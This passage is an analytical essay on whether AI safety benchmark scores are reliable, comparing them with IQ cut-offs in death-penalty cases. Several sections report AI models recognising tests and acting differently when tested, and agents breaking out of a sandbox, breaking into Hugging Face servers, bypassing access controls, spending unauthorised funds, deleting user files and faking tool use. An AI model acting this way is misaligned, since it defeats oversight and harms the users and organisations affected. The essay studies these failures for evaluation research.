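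The average also depends on which benchmarks it includes. Suppose an evaluator adds a second benchmark of harmful tasks, on which both models score as they did on AgentHarm. The models were tied, but their averages are now 0.70 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini, although the evaluator has learned nothing new. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues warn about such double counting. In a suite of four benchmarks that reward refusal and one that penalises it, a model that refused every request would score 0.80.

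Even so, safety scores separate the extremes well. In Khan and Hadfield-Menell's study, Gemma-2 stayed among the three safest of the 13 models across the combinations of prompts and scorers tested, and two of the models without refusals stayed among the four least safe. Ranks in the middle were unstable, and that of one model adapted for finance varied over a span of nine places. Almost any of these benchmarks can be used to exclude the worst models, but a single ranking is not a reliable basis for choosing between two decent ones.

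A score is also useful for tracking one model over time. If a developer runs the same prompts with the same scorer before and after an update, a scorer that is too strict is likely to be too strict both times, so a sudden drop is still a warning. For several benchmarks, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues could estimate the full score from about ten items, each chosen based on the model's earlier answers, which cut the cost by 97 to 99 per cent. A developer can run such a short test every day, though it has all the faults of the full one.

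Defenders of averages can also reply that a composite need not measure one attribute. A consumer price index combines bread prices and rents, which do not rise and fall together, but it still makes sense because its weights reflect what households spend. A safety average could be justified similarly if its weights reflected how often each kind of failure would occur and how much damage it would do. HELM Safety instead weights its five benchmarks equally.

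Yu and colleagues offer a possible start on such weights. They multiply the rate at which a model fails to refuse a kind of request by that kind's share of a collection of real conversations. Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8 per cent of requests about self-harm, a kind that made up 0.05 per cent of real requests, so the expected failure rate is 0.022 × 0.0005, or about 1 in 90,000 requests. It refused 84.8 per cent of requests for sexual content, a kind that made up 5.93 per cent of real requests, so the expected failure rate is 0.152 × 0.0593, or about 1 in 110. (The paper gives about 1 in 830 for sexual content, which does not follow from its own formula.) Expected failures are therefore about 800 times as frequent for sexual content as for self-harm, although the refusal rates differ by 13 percentage points.

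This calculation assumes that the benchmark's prompts resemble what users ask, and it leaves out severity. One bad answer about self-harm may lead to a death, so an evaluator might well give it far more weight than its frequency suggests. How much more depends on the evaluator's values and can't be determined by analyzing the answers. If the evaluator publishes the weights, buyers can at least see them and disagree.

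It is still uncertain whether the averages now in use rank models dependably. Gringras estimated the consistency of rankings from a composite of four safety benchmarks, on a scale from 0, for no consistency, to 1. The estimate was 0.25, but with only six models the plausible range ran from 0 to 0.88, or from useless to very good. He concludes that such a composite should not decide whether a company releases a model.

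## Cut-off scores, measurement error and rare failures

Even a consistent and valid score can't be used to make a decision until someone sets a cut-off and specifies what happens on each side of it. Some people or systems near the cut-off will be misclassified by chance, and moving it reduces one kind of error but increases the other. American courts have argued about such errors for more than twenty years, in cases where an IQ score can determine whether a state may execute a prisoner.

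### How psychologists diagnose intellectual disability now

Clinicians now diagnose intellectual disability by three criteria. The person must have significant limitations in general intellectual functioning and in adaptive functioning (everyday skills such as communicating, handling money and looking after oneself), and both must have begun during childhood or adolescence. In a brief to the Supreme Court, the American Psychological Association (2025) and two other professional bodies write that clinicians have to weigh the three criteria together, and that a diagnosis based only on IQ scores is invalid. Wallin's successful farmers could not receive this diagnosis today, whatever their IQ scores.

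Test makers now scale IQ so that the average is 100 and the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread, is 15. A score about two standard deviations below average, or about 70, counts as significantly low, and roughly 2.3 per cent of people score lower. The legal scholar David Kaye, on his blog for-sci-law (2018), finds no statistical reason to choose 70 over 71 or even 80. He calls the cut-off a convention among experts who want a threshold.

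A person who took the same test many times would not always get the same score, because luck, tiredness and the examiner all affect the result. Psychologists call the average over endless independent sittings the *true score*. The *standard error of measurement* is the typical distance between a single score and the true score. A range of 1.96 standard errors on either side of a score gives a 95 per cent confidence interval. On most IQ tests this is about 5 points each way, so the interval for a score of 74 is roughly 69 to 79.

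This margin covers only chance variation on one test. It does not allow for a test poorly suited to the person, or for differences between tests. The American Psychological Association cites a study in which some young offenders scored 50 to 63 points apart on a brief test and a full one.

### From Atkins to Hamm v. Smith

In *Atkins v. Virginia* (2002), the Supreme Court ruled that executing people with intellectual disability is cruel and unusual punishment. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cruel and Unusual Punishments Clause's Ban on Executing the Intellectually Disabled* (2026), the Court reasoned that they are less to blame for their crimes and less likely to be deterred by the death penalty. It left the states to decide who qualifies. In Goddard's time a low score could lead to people being confined, but in these cases it can save a prisoner's life, so the prisoner's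 lawyers argue for a low IQ and the state for a high one.

Florida refused to consider other evidence of disability unless a prisoner had scored 70 or below. Freddie Hall had seven valid scores between 71 and 80. In *Hall v. Florida* (2014), the Supreme Court rejected Florida's rule, writing that "intellectual disability is a condition, not a number". States could still use a limit of 70 but had to allow for the margin of error. A Texas court dismissed the lower part of the error range around another prisoner's score of 74 because he might have been depressed or not trying. In *Moore v. Texas* (2017), the Supreme Court ruled that such reasons cannot narrow the range. In a post on for-sci-law (2017), Kaye calculates that if the standard error is 2.5 points, a single score must be at least 75 to clear the limit.

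Neither case settled what to do when one person has several scores. An Alabama jury convicted Joseph Smith of a murder committed in 1997. He had five IQ scores: 75 and 74 at school, 72 before his sentencing, and 78 and 74 from experts preparing for a later hearing. Smith's own expert obtained the 78. Alabama required him to prove that his IQ was 70 or below, that he had adaptive deficits and that both had appeared before he was 18.

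Taken alone, the score of 72 is consistent with a true score below 70. The usual margin of 5 points gives a range of 67 to 77, and the examiner testified to a narrower range, 69 to 75. The five scores average 74.6. If their errors are independent, they partly cancel out, and the margin for the average shrinks to 5/√5, or about 2.2 points. The range is then 72.4 to 76.8, entirely above 70.

One objection is that the errors may not be independent. A test that understates a man's ability because he had little schooling may do so every time he takes it. The Court said in *Hall* that even a consistent score is not conclusive, because several examinations may share the same flaw.

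The American Psychological Association also objects to the average itself because it comes out too high when most of the scores are low. Few people do badly on every test they take, so someone who does badly on all of them ranks lower in the population than any one of the scores suggests. CDBC/BCAAN's *Composite score extremity effect* (2024), a note for clinicians, gives an example in which scores of 70, 71 and 72 on parts of a test produce an overall score of 67.

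To calculate such a composite, one adds up the distances from 100 and divides by √(k + k(k − 1)r), where k is the number of scores and r is the correlation between the tests. Smith's scores are 127 points below average in total. With a correlation of 0.9, his composite is 100 − 127/√23, or 73.5. This table compares the two methods, first with independent errors and then supposing that half the error variance (the square of the standard error) is common to all five tests:

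| Method | Estimate | 95% range, independent errors | 95% range, half the error variance shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 74.6 | 72.4 to 76.8 | 70.7 to 78.5 |
| Composite | 73.5 | 71.2 to 75.8 | 69.5 to 77.6 |

On these assumptions, the range includes 70 only if both objections hold. Nobody has measured how much of their error Smith's tests share, and the correlation of 0.9 has been published only for the two latest tests.

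The Criminal Justice Legal Foundation (2025), which supported Alabama, calculated composites of 73.3 for the three older tests and 75.7 for the two newer ones, with ranges of 70 to 77 and 72 to 79. The American Psychological Association replied that the Foundation had wrongly assumed a perfect correlation between two sittings of the same test. The Foundation also used Bayes' rule, which updates a starting probability after each score. It calculated a probability of about 0.01 per cent that the true IQ was below 70.5, whether it started from the whole population or from a group with an average of 70. But this calculation also assumes that the tests' errors are independent. If the tests shared half their error variance, the probability would be roughly 1 per cent.

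A federal district court called it a close case. The court turned to evidence about Smith's life, including his trouble with shopping and keeping a bank account, and found that he was intellectually disabled. An appeals court agreed. On 21 May 2026 the Supreme Court dismissed Alabama's appeal by five votes to four, without deciding how courts should combine scores. Smith therefore remains protected from execution, according to *Hamm v. Smith Explained* by The Arc, a disability organisation that had filed a brief in the case.

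The justices were far apart in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Hamm v. Smith* (2026). Justice Sonia Sotomayor, who supported the dismissal, pointed out that none of the experts had used a formula to combine the scores and that the parties agreed no single formula was required. She also cited a claim that, because of regression to the mean, a cluster of low scores suggests an even lower true score. Regression to the mean works the other way, since an unusually low score is more likely to include bad luck than good. The composite calculation better supports her point.

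Justice Samuel Alito, in dissent, would have let courts use a composite score, the median score (74 in Smith's case) or an expert's judgement of where the scores cluster. He objected most to an earlier ruling in the case that had relied on the lower end of the lowest score's margin of error. The arithmetic supports his objection, since a man with a true IQ of 78 has about a 16 per cent chance of scoring 75 or less on one test, which would bring 70 within the margin. Over five tests with independent errors, his chance of scoring that low at least once is 59 per cent.

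Oklahoma's rule has the opposite fault, because a single score of 76 or more ends a prisoner's claim. A man with a true IQ of 70 would score that high on about 1.6 per cent of tests, but he would have a 7.5 per cent chance of doing so at least once in five tests. Ronnie Fuston had scores of 59, 69, 75 and 81. The Tenth Circuit let his death sentence stand in *Fuston v. Quick* (2026), three months after the dismissal. It held that the Supreme Court had not clearly established a right to a hearing for someone with scores on both sides of 75. Smith's 78 would have ended his claim in Oklahoma. Laura Hoffman objects in the Petrie-Flom Center's *Intellectual Disability, Geography, and a Life-or-Death Decision* (2026) that whether a prisoner with such mixed scores lives can depend on the state.

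### Rare conditions and false labels

Errors near the line matter more when an examiner tests a whole population for a rare condition. Suppose that 2 per cent of children have a condition. A test detects 90 per cent of them (its *sensitivity*) and correctly clears 95 per cent of the others (its *specificity*). These accuracy figures are illustrative and do not describe the Binet scale or any other real test. Among 10,000 children, the results would be:

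| | Has the condition | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test labels the child | 180 | 490 | 670 |
| Test clears the child | 20 | 9,310 | 9,330 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Of the 670 labelled children, 180, or about 27 per cent, have the condition. The test wrongly labels only 5 per cent of healthy children, but healthy children outnumber those with the condition 49 to 1.

The same test's labels are correct much more often where the condition is common. If 30 per cent of the children whom teachers refer to a clinic have it, 2,700 of every 3,050 labels are correct, or 89 per cent. The good results that Goddard and Kuhlmann obtained in institutions therefore could not show how many labels would be wrong if schools tested every pupil.

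A second examination of the 670 labelled children would help. If it were as accurate as the first and its errors were independent, it would confirm 162 of the 180 correct labels and only about 25 of the 490 false ones, so 87 per cent of the remaining labels would be correct. But a child who failed the first test because he spoke little English would probably fail a similar test for the same reason. A second examination is therefore more useful if it relies on another kind of evidence, such as how the child manages at home.

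Unlike the label "feeble-minded", a safety certificate for an AI system means that a test found nothing seriously wrong. Suppose that 2 per cent of AI systems have a dangerous flaw, and that a safety test is as accurate as the test in the table. Of the systems that passed, 99.8 per cent would be free of the flaw, compared with 98 per cent of all systems before testing. To judge how much the certificate adds, a buyer needs to know what share of flawed systems the test catches, which is hard to measure when there are few known examples.

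### What a test without failures can show

A benchmark score has a margin of error too, because the prompts are only a sample of what users might ask. Suppose a chatbot would refuse 94 per cent of a very large set of forbidden questions. On a random sample of 300 of them, it would have more than a one in four chance of reaching China's 95 per cent pass mark.

For severe harms, an evaluator would like to see no failures at all. Suppose that a model answers 1,000 prompts without one. If its true failure rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. The 95 per cent upper bound is the rate at which that probability falls to 5 per cent:

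(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003.

A perfect result on 1,000 questions is therefore compatible with a failure rate of up to about 0.3 per cent. Over 10 million uses, that would mean up to 30,000 failures. The true number could be far lower or even zero, but that result alone is not enough to establish this.

After n trials without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. A perfect result on 12,000 prompts, the size of MLCommons' official AILuminate test, would lower the bound to 0.025 per cent, or 2,500 failures in 10 million uses. To show that a failure occurs less than once in a million uses, an evaluator would need about three million trials without a failure. Running that many prompts may be affordable, but marking the replies is harder. A scorer that wrongly flagged one harmless reply in a thousand would raise 3,000 false alarms, and someone would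 have to check them.

These calculations assume that the trials are independent. Benchmark makers often write several prompts on one theme or reword the same request, and a model is likely to respond to similar prompts in the same way. Suppose that 1,000 prompts consist of 50 requests, each worded in 20 ways, and that the wording never changes how the model responds. The evaluator then has only 50 independent trials, and the upper bound on the failure rate after a perfect result is 5.8 per cent instead of 0.3 per cent.

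The trials must also be representative, so the evaluator should draw them at random from the uses to which the result will apply. Benchmark makers instead choose prompts that they consider good examples of a hazard. Most people never ask a chatbot how to make a weapon, so a benchmark full of such requests will probably overstate how often the model fails in ordinary use. But a benchmark of single prompts may greatly understate the chance that someone who does want a weapon will succeed, because that person can keep rewording the request until something works.

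The bound also covers only failures that the scorer detects. If the scorer misses every dangerous answer in a language it handles badly, testing more prompts in that language will not reveal the problem.

An evaluator can sometimes use other evidence to justify claiming a lower failure rate than test results alone would support. For example, if the system has no access to a bank's payment software, the evaluator doesn't need three million trials to show that it will not send money. A developer might also have good records from an earlier version of the model, but would then have to show that the new version resembles the old one in the relevant way.

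### Where to put the line

Any cut-off score allows some false alarms and some missed cases, so whoever sets it has to decide how many false alarms to accept to avoid one missed case. The American philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists face the same choice. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has to judge that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner thought people should demand more evidence that a drug is free of a lethal poison than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. Philosophers call this the argument from *inductive risk*, the risk of drawing a wrong conclusion from incomplete evidence.

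The argument has a simple mathematical form. Let p be the probability that a person has a condition, F the cost of a false label and M the cost of missing a real case. Labelling the person is the better choice if the expected cost of a miss, pM, is greater than the expected cost of a false label, (1 − p)F. This is so when

p > F / (F + M).

If the label leads only to extra lessons, a school might consider a miss three times as bad as a false label. It should then act on any probability above 25 per cent, so the 27 per cent in the example would be enough. If the label leads to confinement for life, someone might consider a false label 19 times as bad as a miss. The probability would then have to exceed 95 per cent, and the same test result would fall far short.

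Smith's case shows how much depends on these costs. Alabama requires a prisoner to show that he is more likely than not to be disabled, which sets the line at 50 per cent and in effect treats the two errors as equally bad. A judge who thought it 19 times worse to execute a disabled man than to spare one who is not disabled would draw the line at 5 per cent. From Smith's three older scores, the Criminal Justice Legal Foundation calculated a 6 per cent probability that his IQ was in the qualifying range, and considered this too low to help him. The judge with the 5 per cent line would think it high enough to go on to the evidence about his daily life. (The Foundation's figure from the two newer scores was 0.12 per cent, which is too low on either view.)

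Another American philosopher, Richard Jeffrey, made the main objection in 1956. He argued that scientists do not need to accept or reject hypotheses. They can report how probable a hypothesis is and leave the decision to the people who have to act. On this view, a psychologist would report that a prisoner's IQ is probably between 69 and 79, without calling the prisoner "disabled", and a benchmark maker would report that a model's failure rate is probably below 0.3 per cent, without calling the model "safe". A practical advantage is that a school and a law firm can then use the same figures and decide for themselves how much each kind of mistake matters.

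Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who states a probability has already accepted the claim that the probability has that value. This is not very convincing, since the scientist can report uncertainty about the probability too. The philosopher Heather Douglas gave a better answer in 2000, which was that scientists make risky choices before they calculate a probability. In research on whether dioxin causes cancer, for example, pathologists examined slides of rats' livers and had to decide which borderline growths to count as tumours. Different experts counted different numbers on the same slides. A pathologist who counts the doubtful cases reduces the risk of missing a danger but increases the risk of a false alarm.

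Benchmark makers face the same problem when they decide what counts as a failure. In Khan and Hadfield-Menell's study, the share of answers rated unsafe for one set of prompts ranged from 12 to 97 per cent, depending on the scorer. A benchmark maker who follows Jeffrey's advice and publishes only a rate has still decided for the reader what counts as a failure. Publishing the rates under several scorers would show readers how much that decision matters, although someone would still have to choose the scorers.

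Jeffrey's objection points to a real danger that testers will let their wishes influence their results. Douglas answers that the harm a mistake would cause may affect how much evidence a person demands, but must not count as evidence. For example, an examiner who fears wrongly confining a child has good reason to test him again, but not to record a higher score.

The argument also counts against using a single cut-off for very different harms. Under MLCommons' rule for its top grade, eleven bad replies about tax law count the same as eleven about nerve gas, although hardly anyone would consider them equally harmful.

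## Why a safe score in testing may not predict safe behaviour in use

A perfect result on 12,000 prompts puts an upper bound on a model's failure rate only if the model responds to users as it responded to the test. It may respond differently because the developer has fitted it to the test, because it behaves differently when it detects a test, or because people use it under conditions that the test left out. In 2026 OpenAI published comparisons between test results and real use, along with accounts of a series of incidents, so outsiders can partly check whether test results predict behaviour in use for at least one developer.

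### Fitting the model to the test

The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down once governments use them for control. The popular version, Goodhart's law, is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Ulurmak and Kurban apply it to AI benchmarks, using four mechanisms that David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished. In the *regressional* form, choosing the highest score also selects for good luck. In the *extremal* form, a link between score and safety that holds for ordinary models breaks down at the extremes, as with a model that scores highly because it refuses almost everything. In the *causal* form, a developer raises the score by changing something that accompanied safety but did not cause it, such as apologetic wording. In the *adversarial* form, someone uses their knowledge of the test to exploit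 it. A suspiciously high score does not show which of these has happened.

A developer can produce the regressional form just by choosing which results to publish. The chatbot that refuses 94 per cent of forbidden questions has just over a one in four chance of reaching China's pass mark on a single sample. If its developer runs five independent samples and publishes the best result, the chance rises to about 80 per cent.

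Something similar happened on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard where people compare replies from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Shivalika Singh and colleagues reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) that Meta tested 27 private versions there before releasing Llama 4. The version Meta promoted ranked second, but it was an experimental one tuned for conversation, and the publicly downloadable version later ranked far lower. The leaderboard's operators disputed parts of the study. Votes measure what people like, so this is not evidence about safety scores, but a developer could do the same with a safety benchmark.

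A score can also rise because the training data contained the test questions, which researchers call contamination. This can happen by accident, because developers train models on text from the web, where many benchmarks are available. The model may then repeat memorised answers on a knowledge test, while on a safety benchmark it may have learned to refuse the published prompts but few other harmful requests.

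To tell this apart from real improvement, an evaluator needs prompts the developer has not seen. Suppose training raises the refusal rate on 500 published prompts from 80 to 98 per cent. If the rate on 500 new prompts of the same kind rises from 80 to 97 per cent, the training worked. If it rises only to 82 per cent, nearly all the gain was limited to the published prompts. The evaluator should also test harmless requests, because a model that had begun to refuse more requests of every kind would score well on both sets.

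Working towards a benchmark is not dishonest in itself. The benchmark developers who took part in *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026) listed "hill-climbing" (repeatedly changing a model to raise its score) among the intended uses of safety benchmarks, though some doubted that published safety benchmarks mean much. Whether hill-climbing makes a model safer depends on how closely the test resembles use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company built tests from one model's real failures and that improving on those tests led to safer behaviour in use, but it gives no figures for this.

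The usual remedy for contamination is to keep the test secret or renew it. MLCommons hides half of its AILuminate prompts, and LiveBench, a benchmark of ability, takes its questions from recent sources. Secrecy makes memorisation much less likely, but outsiders cannot check hidden prompts for mistakes, and scores on a renewed test are hard to compare with scores on the old one. Renewal also has to be frequent. In the analysis of 60 benchmarks that Ulurmak and Kurban cite, 42.9 per cent of those less than two years old were saturated, compared with 54.5 per cent of those more than five years old. Neither remedy stops a developer that runs the test itself from publishing only its best result.

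### Recognising a test

A model can sometimes distinguish a test from real use even when the test is secret. This ability is called *evaluation awareness*, though it need not involve anything like human awareness. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) separates recognising a test from stating this in words and from acting on it.

Researchers can measure how well a model recognises tests by showing it transcripts and asking whether each came from one. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, collected 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use. They asked 12 models up to five questions about each, such as whether the exchange seemed to arise naturally. Their main measure is AUROC, the probability that a random test transcript gets a higher "test" rating than a random real one, which is 0.5 for guessing and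 1 for perfect discrimination. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than their predecessors.

These figures depend on which transcripts were used. Judges from every company found conversations written by Claude models more like real use, so a different mix of transcripts can change the ranking. A model that answered the questions dishonestly would also appear less able than it is.

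OpenAI found its own tests much easier to identify. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, gave GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own work and asked whether they came from a test. They also searched its *chain of thought*, the reasoning text that a model writes before it answers, for statements that it was in an alignment test and for "metagaming", or reasoning about how people train, test or oversee it:

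| Source of the transcripts | Labelled a test when asked | States that it is in an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT conversations | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Tests for scheming (pursuing hidden aims) | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench (programming) | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |
| AIME (mathematics) | 99.9% | 0% | 1.5% |

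GPT-5.2 could identify nearly every test when asked, but it was much less likely to mention unprompted that it was being tested. It also identified about 99 per cent of the transcripts from two private tests, so keeping them private did not stop the model from recognising them. Exam-style questions and other obvious features of the format seem to explain most of its success.

Other researchers have found rates ranging from close to zero to well over half. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2025 system card (the report a developer publishes with a model) for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the rate of statements about being tested rose from 20 to 80 per cent during training. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026) reports rates below 5 per cent in every condition for 11 of 15 models. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) also found very few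 such statements in tests of whether models exploit loopholes in a task. The rate evidently depends on the test as well as the model.

Counting statements gives only a lower limit on how often models detect tests, because a model can detect a test without saying so. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) therefore trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of six models. For every model, the best classifier separated test prompts from real ones with an AUROC above 0.7. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Anthropic reported in 2026 that an outside evaluator had declined to give an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the tests.

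It is less clear how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. In several studies, models that said they were being tested refused more often and got higher safety scores. But the prompts that look most like tests may also be the most blatantly harmful, which would produce the same pattern. Experiments that alter the internal signal avoid this problem. Li and colleagues cite several in which safety-related behaviour then changed, including one in Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.7. By contrast, *A Calibrated Instrument* cites a 2026 study in which a model's statements that it was being tested had little effect on what it did.

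Recognising a test can also lower a model's safety score. In *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026), Qwen3-32B complied with harmful requests more often when its reasoning treated them as a test of ability. A model might also behave worse in a simulation because nothing it does there has real consequences. So an evaluator who knows that a model recognised the test cannot assume that the score is too high.

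Interpretability researchers, who study models' internal workings, can use the same kind of experiment as a check. Tim Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. When they adjusted its internal activity, it behaved in the test as it did with real users. The method can therefore expose a hidden difference, but the researchers had planted this one, so the result doesn't show that the method would find every such difference in a commercial model. Outside evaluators also rarely have access to those models' internals. Reading the chain of thought is easier but may become less useful. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI found in tests that its Astra model's chain of thought reveals substantially less about possible misbehaviour than its predecessor's did.

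### Long tasks, tools and permissions

Companies now give models tasks that take hours and involve software tools and passwords. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* points out that short benchmarks may miss behaviour that appears only with long-term goals, repeated interactions or tools.

During limited internal use in 2026, an OpenAI model designed to work unaided for very long periods behaved in unwanted ways that the company's existing tests had not captured. In one exercise, the model was told to post results only on the messaging service Slack, but it followed a public benchmark's instructions and posted them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. To do so, it spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the isolated computer meant to contain it. Earlier models had stopped at that point. Their good record of staying inside the sandbox partly reflected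 a lack of persistence, so it was a poor guide to how a more persistent model would behave.

Because OpenAI had restricted access to the model, it could suspend use, write new tests based on the failures, and set up a monitor that judges a whole sequence of actions instead of each one separately. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct, and it judged everything they missed to be minor. This kind of staged release limits the damage from failures that tests miss. It helps less with failures too rare to occur among a few users, and someone still has to notice the failures that do occur. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, suggests looking for them in how users respond to a model.

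OpenAI noticed the most serious incident of the year too late. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that in July the company was measuring its models' hacking ability with ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent has to exploit a software flaw to retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them. Agents stuck on these tasks exchanged messages through a shared system, gained access to the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, to look for solutions. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers. One OpenAI team had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May.

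Goodhart's law helps to explain the agents' behaviour. OpenAI found that complex cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that the training had reinforced it. Most of the agents had already obtained the right answer by cheating. They carried on because they had read that the public version of the test also checks the method. OpenAI's version did not check it, so the break-in did not improve their scores.

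The model mainly responsible for the incident was a prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release, and it ran with fewer safeguards than the company's products have, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. The incident is therefore not a case of a model passing a safety test and then failing after release. ExploitGym measures hacking ability, and OpenAI did not write a test of whether models attack the surrounding infrastructure until after the incident. On that test, adding ChatGPT's standard instructions and software could reduce the tendency to attack more than a hundredfold. The test conditions were more dangerous than ordinary use, so a result from either setting would have been misleading about the other.

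OpenAI has since published many smaller cases. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, counts 19 by 16 October. Most happened in May or June and were discovered or disclosed months later. In one, an agent got past a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. An AI grader marking the agent's work did not consistently flag this, and marked some of the responses correct. In another, an agent under test made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not given it. Several of the 19 cases arose in training or testing, so they show what the models can do but not how often customers encounter such behaviour.

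In one case after a release, by contrast, OpenAI had apparently foreseen the risk. OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), an AI-written entry in an incident database, summarises developers' reports that the model had deleted their files without permission, and adds that OpenAI had warned of potential risks beforehand. If those warnings came from testing, the tests had identified the risk, but the warnings did not prevent the damage.

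Incident reports are the closest thing to an outside check on the tests, but they are incomplete. Forlini (2026), in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*, notes that OpenAI reports cases under its own voluntary framework and that no industry-wide standard exists. A company that searches its records carefully will also appear to have more incidents than one that does not. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that developers keep activity logs and information about the system and its tools, so that investigators can work out what caused an incident. To compare models, people would also need to know how much each one was used, because nineteen incidents in a thousand tasks would be far more alarming than nineteen in a billion.

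### Whether scores have predicted behaviour after release

The most direct comparison of test results with later behaviour comes from Williams and colleagues at OpenAI, who tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour in ChatGPT conversations, from sexual content to lying about the use of tools. For the kinds that involve forbidden content, they also checked whether OpenAI's standard safety tests correctly predicted if a problem would become more or less common with a new model. These tests were made up of real prompts that had caused trouble before. In the 13 cases where the actual rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the tests were right seven times, about as often as a coin toss would be. With so few cases, the tests' long-run success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 25 to 81 per cent.

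For a more realistic test, the researchers then took real conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a message from the user, and had the new model write the next reply. An AI grader counted the misbehaviour in these replies and, later, in real conversations with the new model. This method predicted the right direction in 12 of the 13 cases. GPT-5.2 labelled only 5.1 per cent of the simulated conversations as tests, almost the same percentage as for real ones.

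Tasks that use tools are harder to simulate, because an unreleased model should not act on live systems. The researchers gave another model the original session and a copy of the code, and had it imitate the tools' responses. They showed an AI judge pairs of real and simulated coding sessions and asked which was real. The judge chose the simulated one 49.5 per cent of the time, so it could not tell them apart.

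For GPT-5.4, however, the forecasts were no more accurate overall than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue, partly because many rates had barely changed. The worst error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched for something. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and later found 35.2. Anything the grader overlooks is missing from both the forecast and the measured outcome, and Khan and Hadfield-Menell showed how much a result can depend on the scorer. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10 per cent chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. OpenAI therefore still considers traditional tests better for rare but severe risks.

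Outside evaluators do not have OpenAI's private conversations. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, repeated the exercise with about 100,000 public conversations from 2023 and 2024. On average, their predictions for three recent models were within a factor of about three of the actual rates. But the errors were about 37 times as large for the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely related to agents as for the rest, and agent-related misbehaviour caused the incidents of 2026.

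Both studies predict how often a grader will find misbehaviour in ChatGPT conversations, but they do not predict harm. No published study appears to have shown that a safety benchmark score predicts incidents after release. Researchers would need comparable scores and incident records for many models, along with data on how much people used each one and for what. They would also have to account for the possibility that companies give high-scoring models more freedom, and so more opportunity to do damage. Fernald and Baller traced what became of people whom institutions and schools had labelled feeble-minded, but nobody seems to have done the same for AI systems with good and bad safety scores.

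## Where the comparison holds and where it fails

Without follow-up studies for AI, critics of safety scores look to the history of mental testing for evidence of what can go wrong. Their case rests partly on analogy, which can mislead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the example of the Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid. He argued in 1785 that other planets might have inhabitants because, like the Earth, they orbit the sun, turn on an axis and in several cases have moons. The similarities are real, but having a moon is little evidence that a planet could support life. A good analogy needs shared features that helped produce the outcome in the first case.

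For Goddard's classification and AI safety scores, the argument runs as follows:

1. In Goddard's classification a proxy, the mental age, replaced the construct, the ability to manage one's own affairs.
2. The proxy was least reliable for the people about whom the decision was hardest.
3. Institutions acted on the score.
4. Certifying an AI system as safe by a single score has the same three features.
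5. Such certification is therefore open to the same error, which is to treat a score as the answer to a question on which it is only weak evidence.

### Testing the premises

Goddard's books support the claim that a proxy replaced the construct. He defined feeble-mindedness by how a person managed in life, but his examiners graded people by mental age. He did not use this proxy consistently, though. His field workers diagnosed most relatives without a test, so for them "feeble-minded" meant a bad reputation rather than a low score. He also counted a bad pedigree against a girl of normal intelligence.

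Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, points out that two well-supported claims do not establish a third unless both concern the same object, population, conditions, outcome and period, or there is evidence that the differences do not matter. Even if the Binet scale had measured the Vineland children perfectly and the field workers had described every family accurately, Goddard could not have concluded that low scores ran in the families, because most of the relatives had no scores.

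Companies make similar unsupported inferences about AI products. Reynolds cites sellers of legal-research tools who advertised them as free of hallucinations (invented facts or sources) because of their design. A later evaluation found hallucinations in more than 17 per cent of queries. The sellers may have had good grounds for their claims about the design, but customers needed to know whether they could rely on the answers. Similarly, a safety score describes a model's replies to a set of prompts, while a school wants to know how a product built on that model will respond to its pupils.

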